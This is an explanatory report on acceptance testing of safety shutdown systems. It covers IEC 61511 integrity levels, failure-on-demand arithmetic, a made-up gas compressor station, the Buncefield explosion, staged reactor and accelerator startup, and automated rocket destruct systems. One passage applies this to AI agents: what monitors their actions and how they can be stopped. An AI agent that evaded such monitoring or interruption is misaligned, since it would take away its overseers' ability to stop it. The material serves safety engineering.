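# Acceptance testing of AI monitoring and shutdown systems before they operate in safety-critical settings

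## What are AI monitoring and shutdown systems, and what does it mean to accept one?

An AI monitoring and shutdown system detects a dangerous condition and stops the equipment or software causing it. Either the detector or what it monitors is built with machine learning. Accepting such a system means deciding, based on tests and reviews, that people may depend on it. This decision is made before the hazard is present.

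Shutdown systems are much older than AI. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* lists emergency shutdown in chemical plants, automatic train stops, emergency stops on machinery and airbags in cars. Refineries, chemical works and gas plants follow an international standard for these systems, IEC 61511, and much of the vocabulary of acceptance comes from it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009) reproduces the text of the standard's first edition, published in 2003. A second edition of the standard followed in 2016.

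### The parts of a safety function

Engineers specify and test a safety function, meaning the whole chain that detects a hazard, triggers a response and brings the equipment to a safe state. A safe state is one in which the hazard is removed or contained, for example with valves closed or power off. A sensor at the start of the chain measures pressure, flow or the level in a tank. A logic solver, usually a small industrial computer or a set of relays, compares the measurement with a limit. The final element then acts physically, as when a valve closes, a breaker opens or a brake engages. If any one of these parts fails, the function fails, so a working detector gives no protection if the valve is stuck.

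A plant also has an ordinary control system, which keeps the process running as its operators want. It is easy to confuse with a shutdown system because the two use similar hardware. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* gives the example of a storage tank whose control system regulates filling through a control valve. If that valve opens by mistake, the tank may overflow, so the designers add a second level transmitter, a second logic solver and a shutdown valve, all used only to prevent overfilling.

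The duplication matters because a fault in a shared part can affect both systems at once. Suppose one transmitter serves both and sticks at a low reading. The control system keeps filling the tank, and the shutdown system, which receives the same false reading, does nothing. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables two or more supposedly independent parts. The 2003 text from the Bureau of Indian Standards lets designers share a device in this way only if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. In *Guidelines on Safety Instrumented Systems in Major Hazards Installations* (2020), Singapore's Ministry of Manpower (MOM) also limits the protection that designers can claim from an ordinary control system to a tenfold reduction in risk, unless that system meets the stricter requirements of IEC 61511.

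Stopping a machine can be unsafe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI in physical machines, points out that a robot that is balancing or holding a load may do harm if it goes limp. Such a robot may need a controlled transition to the least dangerous posture available. The specification therefore has to define the safe state before anyone can test whether the system reaches it.

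### Where the AI sits

A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from written rules. The scope of an acceptance test depends largely on where the component sits relative to the safety function.

In the most conservative arrangement, AI runs the process and a conventional shutdown system supervises it. For instance, a learned controller might set the speed of a compressor, while a separate pressure transmitter and a fixed limit cut the power if the pressure climbs too high. The safety function contains no learned component, so the established tests still apply to it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a monitor can treat the AI as a black box. The monitor uses independent measurements to work out the state of the system, then checks that state against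 rules that experts wrote in advance. This approach works when engineers can identify the hazard, measure it and write a rule for it.

Some hazards cannbe detected by comparing a single number with a limit. A camera image contains no such number, and for complex vision tasks Dario and colleagues see no straightforward alternative to a deep neural network. In these cases the learned detector triggers the shutdown itself. This makes it part of the safety function, which cannot respond to a hazard the detector fails to recognise.

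AI agents need yet another kind of monitor. An agent is a program in which an AI model, typically a language model, plans a task and carries it out through software tools, for example by editing files, running commands, sending messages or placing orders. The chain of sensor, decision and final element still makes sense as an analogy. The sensor is a record of what the agent does. The decision comes from a fixed rule, another model that scores the record, or a human reviewer. The final element is whatever ends the agent's process, withdraws its access rights or cuts its network connection. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* uses the term "governability" for whether authorised people or supervisory mechanisms can observe, constrain and interrupt a system, though the survey covers purely digital systems only where they affect physical action. The analogy is weakest for the safe state.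 Closing a valve holds back gas, but stopping an agent may leave a database half rewritten and does not by itself recall a payment the agent has already sent.

### Misses, spurious trips and integrity levels

A demand is an event in which the safety function is needed. A miss is a demand on which the function fails to act or acts too late. A spurious trip is a shutdown when there was no hazard. Many plants hold their shutdown valves open with power or air pressure, so a broken wire causes a spurious trip, which interrupts production but leaves the plant safe. A valve that has rusted open can go unnoticed until someone needs it closed, and then it causes a miss. With a learned detector, the alarm threshold also trades misses against spurious trips. A lower threshold catches more faint leaks but produces more false alarms from steam or fog.

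The central measure is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the safety function fails to act when needed. IEC 61511 groups the required values into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The bands below come from *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) and apply in low-demand mode, where the function is needed no more than once a year. The risk reduction is one divided by the PFD.

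| Level | PFD in low-demand mode | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | more than 10, up to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | more than 100, up to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | more than 1,000, up to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | more than 10,000, up to 100,000 times |

A single function at SIL 4 is rare in the process industries, and under the 2003 standard, designers should avoid one where they reasonably can because that performance is hard to achieve and maintain. The bands also do not automatically apply to AI agents. A busy agent might place several demands a day on its monitor. Engineers often count dangerous failures per hour instead for functions in constant or frequent use.

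A shutdown system is hard to trust because it rarely has to act. Operators notice a broken control valve quickly because the process drifts. A shutdown valve may stand open for years, and if it seizes during that time, nothing looks different. Automatic self-checks reveal some dangerous faults, but the rest stay hidden until the next test or the next time the system has to act.

The standard calculation of PFD assumes that hidden dangerous faults arise in a component at a constant rate of λ per hour, and that a test every τ hours finds any such fault and leads to a full repair. The chance that the component is out of action is near zero just after a test, then grows roughly in a straight line to about λτ just before the next one. The component's PFD is the average over that interval, λτ/2. Lundteigen and Rausand use a rate of two faults per million hours and a yearly test, for which the formula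 gives a PFD of about 0.009. They also calculate that about 56 yearly tests would pass, on average, before one found a fault. An engineer could therefore test that component for a whole career without finding a fault, even though it is out of action for about three days a year on average.

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) of a whole chain is approximately the sum of the PFDs of its sensor, logic solver and final element, as long as each PFD is small and the parts fail independently.

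### An invented example: the compressor station

The following case is invented. A compressor station pushes natural gas along a pipeline. Infrared cameras overlook the compressors and pipework, and a neural network, trained on images with and without escaping gas, examines the pictures. When the network reports a leak, a logic solver closes the isolation valves that separate the station from the pipeline. The owner has written this specification:

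| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Escaping gas that could ignite |
| Safe state | Isolation valves fully closed, until a person resets them |
| Expected demands | About one real leak in ten years |
| PFD, end to end | No more than 0.01 |
| Response time | 60 seconds from the start of the leak to closed valves |
| Spurious trips | No more than one a year |
| Operating domain | Day and night, with rain, fog and snow |

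The operating domain is the range of conditions in which the owner claims the system works. The response time is measured from the start of the leak. If it were measured from when the network first reported gas, a leak that the network never reported would not count as late.

A PFD of exactly 0.01 is the strictest value in SIL 1; SIL 2 begins just below it. According to Lundteigen and colleagues, the accident rate equals the demand rate times the PFD. If there is one leak every ten years, a PFD of 0.01 leaves one unstopped leak every thousand years. The spurious trip limit looks generous by comparison. A system that just meets it could wrongly close the valves ten times for each real leak, which would give the station's staff some reason to doubt its alarms.

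The 0.01 limit covers the whole chain, so the detector can have only part of it. For a conventional function in another plant, Lundteigen and colleagues use hypothetical but realistic rates of three hidden faults per million hours for a safety valve and 0.1 for a logic solver. If the station's isolation valves are treated as one such valve and tested once a year, the valve alone has a PFD of 0.013, which exceeds the limit. With a test every six months, the valve and the logic solver together take up about 0.007. That leaves roughly 0.003 for the cameras and the network, or about one missed leak in 300, so on these figures a detector that catches 99 leaks in 100 is not good enough.

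The formula also doesn't show how the network would reach its share, because it describes parts that work on the day of installation and break at some random later time. A network that cannot recognise gas in fog had that weakness from the start. The standard classifies such faults as systematic, meaning they come from design, specification or software, and hardware failure statistics do not predict them.

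### From verification to proof test

A system goes through several similarly named activities between design and use. Verification continues throughout the project and compares the result of each stage with that stage's requirements. For the station, this could include checking that the valve logic matches its drawings. Before delivery, the supplier may hold a factory acceptance test, mainly of the logic solver and its software. Commissioning follows installation and mostly checks physical readiness, such as whether the electrical earthing is sound, the instruments are calibrated and all packing material has been removed. Validation, which engineers also call the site acceptance test, comes after commissioning and demonstrates that the installed safety function meets its written safety requirements.

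Validation can only show that a system meets its specification. If the owner had forgotten to include fog in the operating domain, the station could pass every test and still be unable to see in fog.

Acceptance is a decision that people make, not a result in a test report. The closest equivalent in the 2003 Bureau of Indian Standards text is an assessment that must take place before the hazard is present, in this case before gas enters the station. The assessors confirm, among other things, that the installed system matches its specification, validation is complete, staff are trained, and operating and emergency procedures are in place. Start-up is then a hold point, a stage that nobody may pass until the responsible people have reviewed and signed the specified evidence.

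The standard prescribes these activities but mostly doesn't specify who signs. The project's safety plan and national law determine that. The table shows a common division of the work, which contracts may change.

| Activity | Who commonly signs |
|---|---|
| Verification | The engineers responsible for the stage, and a reviewer |
| Commissioning | The installation contractor and the plant's engineers |
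| Validation | The operating company, with the supplier as witness |
| Acceptance | The operating company's management, on the assessors' advice |
| Proof test | The technicians who carried it out |

Under the 2003 text, the assessment team must include at least one senior, competent person from outside the design team, and the plant's records must name whoever carried out each proof test.

A proof test is a periodic check, after start-up, for hidden faults that would stop the function from working. The PFD formula λτ/2 holds only if the test finds those faults. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), reports that tests sometimes miss them. The reasons include parts that a test would destroy, such as canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, parts that staff cannot test in the usual way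 while the process runs, and methods that overlook some ways of failing. At the compressor station, technicians might release a little gas in front of a camera twice a year and watch the valves close. That would catch a dead camera or a seized valve, but it would not repeat the validation, because a small release in clear weather covers very little of the operating domain.

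## How does a process plant test a shutdown system before start-up?

Engineers test the compressor station's shutdown function several times before any gas enters the station. Each test covers more of the installation than the last, starting with the control cabinet in a workshop and finishing with the real valves on site. The textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems* gives the usual order as factory acceptance test (FAT), installation checks, site validation and safety assessment, followed by training, handover and start-up.

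The current requirements come from the 2016 edition of IEC 61511, which made many recommendations mandatory, according to Process Online's *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance*. Derbyshire's *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means* (2016), written shortly before that edition was published, reports that the site tests changed little. The 2003 edition is therefore still a fair guide to what those tests involve.

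### The specification and its cause-and-effect table

Testers compare the system with its safety requirements specification, the document that states what each safety function must do, how quickly and how reliably. The 2003 edition only recommended that this document be clear, precise and verifiable. The 2016 edition requires this, along with a list of the field devices belonging to each function. Derbyshire gives a practical reason for the stricter rule. A technician who has to leaf through 25 pages of project history to find one setting will probably stop using the specification.

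Planners also have to set the pass criteria before the test. Otherwise a team could decide afterwards that a slow valve was fast enough. The standard's key requirements include defining the criteria and procedures for every phase in advance, according to training slides from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2022).

Engineers usually summarise the logic in a cause-and-effect table. Each row is something that can happen, and each column is an action the system can take. An invented table for the compressor station might look like this:

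| Cause | Close isolation valves | Stop compressors | Sound alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector reports a leak | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone presses the manual stop | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Valves lose their air pressure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logic solver loses the detector's signal | No | No | Yes |

The testers trigger one cause at a time and check every column, including the ones where nothing should happen. With four causes and three effects, they have twelve results to check. Four causes that can each be present or absent make 16 combinations, but the table covers only the four with a single cause present. A thorough tester would also try some of the others, such as pressing the manual stop after the detector's signal has failed.

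The owner chose the response in the last row. Closing the valves whenever the signal fails would be safer, but every loose cable would then cause a trip that counts towards the limit of one spurious trip a year. With only an alarm, the station runs unprotected until somebody repairs the detector. If staff bypass the function during the repair, the 2016 edition requires a stated maximum time for the bypass and some other protection in the meantime.

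In Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025), Ed Marszal, a safety engineer who has contributed to the American committee on IEC 61511 since 1994, discusses two rules in the standard that affect the table. The process has to stay in its safe state until an operator intervenes, and manual shutdown has to be independent of the logic solver. The station's stop button therefore needs its own connection to the valves, so that it still works if the logic solver fails.

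### A response-time budget

The station's specification requires the valves to be closed within 60 seconds of the start of a leak. A response-time budget divides that time among the parts of the chain, so engineers can test each part against its own limit. The figures below are invented.

| Step | Seconds allowed | Where engineers can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Gas spreads far enough for a camera to see it | 10 | On site, with a controlled gas release |
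| Detector reports the leak | 12 | In the workshop with recorded images, then on site |
| Logic solver reads the report and switches its output | 1 | In the workshop |
| Air leaves the valve's actuator | 3 | On site |
| Valve travels from open to closed | 24 | On site |
| Margin | 10 | |
| Total | 60 | |

The budget matters because most site tests time only part of the chain. If technicians send a leak signal to the logic solver and start a stopwatch, they measure only the last three steps, which should take 28 seconds. If a stiff valve takes 40 seconds to travel, the stopwatch shows 44 seconds. That is under the 60-second limit, but adding the 22 seconds for the gas and the detector brings the full response to 66. The pass mark for this test therefore has to be the 28 seconds budgeted for those three steps.

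A valve may also move more slowly against flowing gas than in an empty pipe, where technicians will probably test it. The margin has to cover that difference, or the engineers need the manufacturer's data on how the valve closes under pressure.

### The factory acceptance test

Before the factory acceptance test (FAT), the supplier assembles the logic solver's processor, power supplies and input and output cards in a cabinet and loads the program. The real sensors and valves are not there yet, so test engineers feed in simulated signals and read the outputs. They work through the cause-and-effect table, measure how fast the logic responds, disable parts of the system to check that it responds correctly, and test its communication with the ordinary control system.

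Testers also cut the power. Kenexis recommends cutting one power supply, then all of them, and then restoring power to see what the system does. It should restart in a known safe state. A logic solver that resumes where it left off might open valves that had closed when the power failed.

In the 2003 text from the Bureau of Indian Standards, the whole clause on the factory acceptance test (FAT) was informative, so a plant could comply with the standard without following the clause. The 2016 edition requires planners to decide whether a project needs a FAT. If it does, the written plan must cover twelve items, up from nine recommended ones. The additions include the system's reaction to a power failure and the hazards of the test itself, such as stored energy. The 2016 clause still has the heading "Recommendations", which Marszal regards as a long-standing mistake because the matching part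 of every other clause sets requirements.

The stated purpose of the FAT also changed, from testing the logic solver and its software in 2003 to testing the safety system's devices in 2016. Those devices could include sensors and valves. Derbyshire expected little practical effect, and Marszal says the FAT still covers only the logic solver 99 times out of 100. His rule of thumb is that equipment needs a FAT if someone had to engineer and assemble it for the particular project, so an off-the-shelf pressure transmitter doesn't need one. The station's leak detector would, although a workshop test would mostly use recorded images.

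To pass, the system must produce the outputs predicted in the plan, and the result applies to a defined version of the logic solver. Marszal counts the program and the wiring and layout drawings as part of that version. He describes no fixed rule on who must be independent of whom. The supplier usually runs the test while the buyer watches. The buyer has a financial reason to be strict, because faults cost less to correct before the cabinet leaves the workshop.

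Another standard, IEC 62381, describes acceptance tests for automation systems in general, including those with no safety role. CENELEC (2024), the European standards body, adopted the standard's latest edition to replace the 2012 edition. The standard describes a FAT, a site acceptance test (SAT), and an integration test at each location to check that separate systems work together. BSI's *Automation systems in the process industry* notes that it does not cover the validation of safety systems, which falls under IEC 61511. A contractor could therefore hand over a signed SAT that satisfies IEC 62381 before anyone has completed the safety validation, which engineers also call a SAT.

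### Loop tests and validation on site

Once installers have connected the field equipment, technicians test each loop, the path from one instrument through the logic solver to a display or a valve. Many instruments report their reading as an electric current, from 4 milliamps at the bottom of the range to 20 at the top. Suppose the station also has a conventional pressure trip, with a transmitter that covers 0 to 100 bar and a trip point of 80 bar. The current at that point should be 4 + 16 × 0.8 = 16.8 milliamps. A technician connects a hand pump to the transmitter, raises the pressure slowly and records the pressure at which the logic solver trips. If the tolerance is 1 bar, a trip anywhere from 79 to 81 bar passes.

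Disconnecting the transmitter and feeding 16.8 milliamps into the cable would be quicker, but it would test only the cable and what comes after it, so a transmitter that reads 10 bar too low would go unnoticed. The standard allows testing in segments as well as from end to end, though Kenexis warns that testing in segments takes great care. Similarly, testing the leak detector by sending the logic solver a false leak report checks the wiring and the valves but not the cameras or the network.

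If the installation differs from the drawings, a competent person has to judge whether the difference affects safety. The plant corrects the equipment if it does and updates the drawings if it doesn't.

Validation then tests the finished function against the specification. The table applies some of the checks in the 2003 list to the station, with invented pass marks.

| What the test covers | What technicians do | Pass |
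|---|---|---|
| Closing time | Send a leak signal and time the valves | Fully closed within 28 seconds |
| Leakage | Pressurise one side of a closed valve and measure what gets through | Less than the specified rate |
| Loss of power or air | Cut each supply, then restore it | Valves close and stay closed |
| Loss of signal | Disconnect the detector | Alarm sounds, valves stay open |
| Reset | Remove the leak signal, wait, then press reset | Valves stay closed until the reset |
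| Bypass | Send a leak signal with the bypass on, then with it off | Valves close only with the bypass off |
| Manual stop | Press the button while the logic solver is holding the valves open | Valves close |

The specification needs a numerical limit for leakage because a closed valve can still let gas past a worn seal. The 2003 list also includes impossible readings, electromagnetic interference and faults in the ordinary control system, and the safety function must work despite all of them. As well as steady running, validation has to cover start-up and maintenance, because staff often use overrides then.

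When a result differs from the expected one, the team has to analyse the difference and decide whether to continue or change the system. If a valve in the station's test took 31 seconds, for instance, someone would have to justify using three seconds of the margin. The 2016 edition requires a written record of this analysis. Derbyshire welcomed the change because in his experience teams often wrote nothing down, so nobody could check the decision later.

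The 2003 text requires the plan to name the people who carry out validation and to state how independent they must be, but it does not set one level of independence. In practice the owner decides. One plant may accept tests by the team that installed the equipment, while another may bring in an outside company.

Testing can leave the system in a dangerous condition. To test one part, engineers often bypass another or "force" a signal, which means typing in a value that replaces the real reading. A forgotten force could keep the detector's signal to the logic solver fixed at "no gas", whatever the cameras show. After validation and before the hazard is present, staff must therefore remove every force, return every bypass to its normal position and clear out any test fluids.

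### Permission to introduce the hazard

The next step is the functional safety assessment, which must be done before gas arrives and is led by a senior assessor from outside the design team. Derbyshire notes that this was the only assessment the 2003 edition required, and that the 2016 edition adds periodic assessments during operation. He also reports that the British regulator looks for evidence of the functional safety assessment in its own reviews before start-up.

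In the United States, federal law requires a pre-startup safety review at plants that hold large enough quantities of highly hazardous chemicals. The rule is 29 CFR 1910.119, from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Before those chemicals enter a new process, the employer must confirm four things:

- The construction and equipment match the design specifications.
- Adequate safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place.
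- The employer has carried out a hazard analysis and dealt with its recommendations.
- Every employee who will operate the process has completed training.

The review also applies to significant modifications. It covers the whole process, so it is broader than an assessment of the shutdown system, but the paragraph sets no probability of failure on demand and does not require a reviewer from outside the project. A plant could satisfy it without showing that a safety function reaches its integrity level, which is one reason to carry out the IEC 61511 assessment as well.

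Both reviews treat the arrival of the hazard as a single threshold, whereas some other industries increase the hazard in steps.

### When the specification is wrong

In *Out of Control*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sorted 34 incidents involving control systems by the phase in which the main cause arose. Specification accounted for 44 per cent, or 15 incidents. Changes after commissioning accounted for 21 per cent, design and implementation for 15 per cent, and operation and maintenance for another 15 per cent. Only 6 per cent, or two incidents, came from installation and commissioning.

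The sample is small, so even if these incidents were a random selection, the true share for specification could plausibly lie anywhere from about 30 to 60 per cent. The figure for installation may also be low partly because technicians find some wiring faults during loop tests, before they can cause an incident. Still, the count supports the conclusion that a large share of the errors that get through begin in the specification, where a FAT or a validation is least likely to find them.

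The compressor station's specification could contain such an error. It defines the safe state as closed isolation valves, but the pipework between those valves might hold enough gas to feed a fire for several minutes. The valves could then close in 20 seconds and pass every test in the table while the fire kept burning, because nobody had specified a vent to release the trapped gas somewhere safe. Repeating the validation would not reveal this mistake. The hazard analysts and the assessors have to check whether closing the valves removes the hazard.

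### The Buncefield switch

On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. *Buncefield*, published in 2011 by the COMAH Competent Authority, the regulators responsible for major accident hazards, reports that the tank's level gauge stuck at 3.05 the following morning. The tank kept filling, but the control room display showed a constant level, too low to set off any of the gauge's three alarms.

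The tank also had an independent high-level switch, set above those alarms, that should have closed the pipeline valves but didn't. Petrol was overflowing by 5.37 and formed a cloud of vapour about 360 metres across, which exploded shortly after 6 o'clock. More than 40 people were injured, though nobody died, and the fire lasted five days.

The switch had a hanging weight. When the tank's floating lid rose far enough to lift the weight, a magnet moved and triggered the shutdown. Technicians could test the switch without filling the tank by raising a lever on the outside, which moved the magnet as the lid would have. In normal use the lever had to be horizontal. The same model could also detect low levels, and technicians tested that version by lowering the lever. Lowering the lever on a high-level switch disabled the switch.

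A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal. The contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, installed the switch without one, apparently because its staff thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering. After periodic tests, technicians left the lever either in the disabled position or free to fall into it. The switch could therefore pass a test and then stop working as soon as the technician let go of the lever.

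The lever test could not have revealed this fault, because raising the lever took the switch out of its disabled position. A better test would have lifted the weight with the lever where the technician intended to leave it. Even then, the switch might have passed when it was installed in July 2004 if the lever happened to be horizontal, so someone also had to ask what kept the lever there. The 2003 requirement to return every bypass to its normal position would have helped only if the staff had recognised the lever as a kind of bypass, and it appears that nobody at Motherwell knew what the padlock was for. After the explosion the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below horizontal, so a padlock is no longer needed to keep the switch working.

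The depot also relied on the switch more heavily than a low-demand calculation allows for. The gauge had stuck 14 times in a little over three months, or about once a week. Staff often freed the gauge by raising it to the top and letting it settle, so most of these failures did not become demands on the switch. But the gauge was too unreliable for anyone to safely assume that the switch would face only one demand a year. The regulators found that supervisors did not always log the fault and that the operations manager did not know how often it happened.

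An ordinary site test would have caught another fault at the depot. The control room screen showed a red emergency stop button that was meant to close the valves beside the tanks, but nobody had ever connected it. Several supervisors did not know this, and the COMAH Competent Authority found that Motherwell's staff had never tested the button. Pressing it once before the depot relied on it would have exposed the problem, although even a working button might have taken several minutes to close the valves.

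## How do other industries introduce the hazard in stages?

Reactor owners, accelerator operators and launch ranges test the protection system while the hazard is absent or weak, raise the hazard a little, test again, and continue only if the results are good. A fault that appears early does less damage and costs less to repair.

Introducing a hazard in stages works only if operators can reduce the hazard and tests at the lower level are informative about the higher one. Reactors mostly meet both conditions. At the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, engineers could lower the current in the magnets, but running at low current did not reveal a fault that wrecked part of the machine at high current. Engineers cannot fly a rocket at a tenth of its hazard, so launch ranges have instead given the protection system its authority in stages.

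### Starting a nuclear reactor

A reactor makes heat from a chain reaction, in which neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. Control rods absorb neutrons, so rapidly inserting all of them stops the reaction. Engineers call this a scram. The reactor protection system detects dangerous conditions and triggers the scram. It is a safety function like the compressor station's, with the control rods as its final element.

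The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Regulatory Guide 1.68, *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (fourth revision, 2013), divides the testing of a new reactor into five phases. The trip in the last column shuts the reactor down when the neutron level, and with it the power, gets too high.

| Phase | Main tests on the protection system | Setting of the high-neutron trip |
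|---|---|---|
| Before fuel loading | Response times, all combinations of logic, trip settings, bypasses, loss of power | Simulated signals only |
| Fuel loading | Response of the neutron instruments to a test source; once the core is full, trip points, manual scram and rod insertion times | About 1 per cent of full power during loading |
| First criticality | Confirmation that the protection and emergency shutdown systems are ready | Lowest value, about 5 to 20 per cent |
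| Low power, normally under 5 per cent | Trips and alarms for the low-power range, rod insertion at operating temperature | No separate figure |
| Rise to full power | Rod insertion times in real scrams, response of the whole plant to sudden events | No more than 20 per cent beyond the next power level |

The owner lowers the power level at which the reactor automatically shuts down to suit each phase of testing. If the power rises unexpectedly while the team is working towards 25 per cent, the reactor shuts down well before it reaches half power, where nobody has tested it yet.

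Testing all combinations of logic before fuel loading matters because many protection systems act only when several channels agree. Suppose four channels measure the same quantity and the system triggers a scram when at least two indicate danger. The four channels have 16 possible combinations, of which 11 should cause a scram. Testing one channel at a time would cover only four combinations, none of which should cause a scram, so the test would never show that the system can shut down the reactor.

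Loading the fuel introduces the hazard, because enough fuel in the wrong arrangement could start a chain reaction. The crew therefore counts neutrons throughout loading. In the simplest model, the count is proportional to 1/(1 − k), where k is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. At k = 1 the reaction sustains itself, which is called criticality. The crew plots the starting count divided by the current count. This ratio falls towards zero as k approaches 1.

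The same plot guides the later approach to first criticality. Suppose a detector registers 10 neutrons a second at the start and 20 a second after the crew withdraws the rods ten steps. The ratio of the starting rate to the current rate has fallen from 1 to 0.5, so a straight line through the two points reaches zero, the predicted critical position, at 20 steps. Real plots usually curve, and the crew repeats the calculation as it withdraws the rods further. The NRC recommends that the owner predict the critical rod position beforehand and decide what to do if the measurements disagree. It also recommends limiting power growth to a rate equivalent to a tenfold rise in about 69 seconds.

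Once the reactor core is full, engineers time how quickly each control rod goes in. They retest any rod whose time is more than two standard deviations from the group average, perhaps three times. If the times follow a bell curve, about 5 per cent of healthy rods, or two or three in a group of 50, will fall outside that range by chance, so retesting is needed to tell which rods are actually slow.

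At full power, the team deliberately causes some of the events that the protection has to handle. It trips the turbine, closes all the main steam valves and disconnects the generator from the grid. Engineers compare the plant's response with predictions based on realistic values rather than the pessimistic ones used in accident analysis, because a plant could easily do better than a pessimistic prediction even if the model behind it were wrong.

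The NRC recommends ordering the tests so that "plant safety is never entirely dependent on the performance of untested" equipment. Systems that engineers have already tested, such as the scram and the cooling systems, must therefore be able to keep the reactor safe if the untested equipment fails. Some equipment can only be fully tested with a hot core. The main steam valves, for example, cannot close against a strong flow of steam until the reactor is producing steam. The NRC also advises against running any test in a configuration that the plant's accident analysis does not cover, since nobody would then know whether the other protection was enough.

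Pressurised-water reactors should have hold points at about 25, 50 and 75 per cent of full power. At each one, people designated by the owner review the results and approve the next step. NRC inspectors watch some of the tests and audit selected results. They can also examine the procedures about 60 days in advance, but this does not count as approval. The owner therefore decides when to move past each hold point, even though it loses money for every week the reactor stays below full power. The NRC has more control over fuel loading. Under one of its two licensing routes, the licence lists checks that the plant must pass before any fuel is loaded.

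Owners do not have to repeat every test at every plant. Westinghouse's *AP1000 Design Control Document*, for a standardised reactor, limits some tests to the first plant or the first three. One of these tests opens valves that rapidly lower the pressure in the reactor, which puts heavy thermal stress on the components. Westinghouse argues that the result would barely differ between plants of the same design. A company with several compressor stations could make the same argument for identical valves. Its case would be weaker for the leak detector, because the cameras view a different scene at each station.

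The 2013 revision was still the latest in February 2026, according to *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, NRC's list of its guides. In a 2023 review, NRC staff found no problems with the guide's technical content but decided to revise it, mainly to merge it with related guides and update its references to international standards. They planned to publish a draft in 2024. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a 2026 NRC proposal, may bring a larger change as part of a wholesale revision of the agency's regulations.

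### Weak beams at the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, sends bunches of protons around a ring 26.7 kilometres long. In *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, Sakharov (2026) calculates the energy stored in a beam by multiplying the number of bunches, the number of protons in each bunch and the energy of each proton. Operators can start with low values of all three.

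In a particle accelerator, one bunch of 5 billion protons at 0.45 trillion electronvolts holds about 360 joules, roughly enough to lift 36 kilograms by a metre. A beam close to the machine's design, with 2,800 bunches of 100 billion protons each at 7 trillion electronvolts, holds about 310 million joules. That is nearly 900,000 times as much, and it could badly damage the accelerator if the beam hit one spot.

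Beam-loss monitors, radiation detectors placed along the ring, detect protons that stray from the beam. An interlock system collects signals from these monitors and many other sources, and withdraws permission for the beam when something is wrong. Magnets then steer the beam out of the ring into the beam dump, a large block that absorbs it. The protons circle the ring about 11,000 times a second, so the sequence has to run automatically.

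Operators can test this chain with real protons by using a weak beam, which has too little energy to do much harm if part of the chain fails. They can steer the beam into an obstacle, check that the nearest monitors register the loss, and confirm that the rest of the beam reaches the dump. They then raise the intensity in steps, and as Sakharov points out, machine protection helps determine how far they can go. Operators need to repeat some tests along the way. For instance, protons with more energy are harder to bend, so a successful test of the dump at low energy does not establish that its magnets can remove a high-energy beam.

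### The accident of September 2008

The magnets also store energy. A circuit with inductance L and current I stores ½LI² of energy, so doubling the current quadruples it. Engineers can therefore test the magnets at low current first, without any beam in the machine.

On 19 September 2008, engineers were running such powering tests in sector 3–4, one of eight sectors of the ring. An electrical fault in a joint between the superconducting cables of neighbouring magnets developed into an arc, which caused extensive damage and released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. A superconductor carries current without resistance, but the joint had a small resistance, which produced heat. The protection system monitored for the much larger voltages that appear when a magnet stops superconducting, so it did not react in time.

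A joint like this can pass the early stages, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose its resistance is 0.2 millionths of an ohm, the surrounding helium can carry away 10 watts of heat, and the protection system reacts at 100 millivolts.

| Current | Voltage across the joint | Heat in the joint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 amps | 0.4 millivolts | 0.8 watts | Joint stays cold |
| 6,000 amps | 1.2 millivolts | 7.2 watts | Joint stays cold |
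| 8,000 amps | 1.6 millivolts | 12.8 watts | Joint overheats |

The first two stages would give no sign of trouble, and at 8,000 amps the joint would begin to overheat while the voltage was still far below the protection system's threshold. A more sensitive voltmeter would have detected the defect at 2,000 amps, where it already produced a measurable 0.4 millivolts. Raising the current in smaller steps would not have helped, because the danger begins abruptly at about 7,100 amps. Passing a low-hazard stage is good evidence only if the instruments can detect, at that stage, the faults that matter later.

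The accident also exposed an error in the safety analysis. Sakharov reports that the actual helium flow was substantially greater than CERN's earlier estimate of the largest credible release. Testing the equipment against that estimate could not have revealed the error. CERN reassessed the scenario, changed its protection measures and studied the safety of people in the tunnels.

### Giving authority to a rocket's destruct system

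A rocket that strays off course can endanger people on the ground, so rockets launched from American ranges carry a flight termination system that can destroy them in the air. Until 2017, a range safety officer on the ground sent the destruct command by hand, according to DSIAC, a US defence information centre. In an automated system, a computer on the rocket makes that decision. Mobility Engineering's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable* describes one such unit, which compares sensor data with limits set for each mission. The computer follows rules that people wrote beforehand, so it isn't a learned component.

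Development began without rockets, with NASA testing an early system on the road in February 2005. NASA's *Autonomous Flight Safety System September 27, 2005, Aircraft Test* describes how engineers then flew it near Kennedy Space Center in a privately owned single-engine plane, using live data to check several basic flight safety rules. A light aircraft suits this purpose because its pilot can deliberately cross an imaginary safety boundary, and nobody is in danger if the computer wrongly takes no action.

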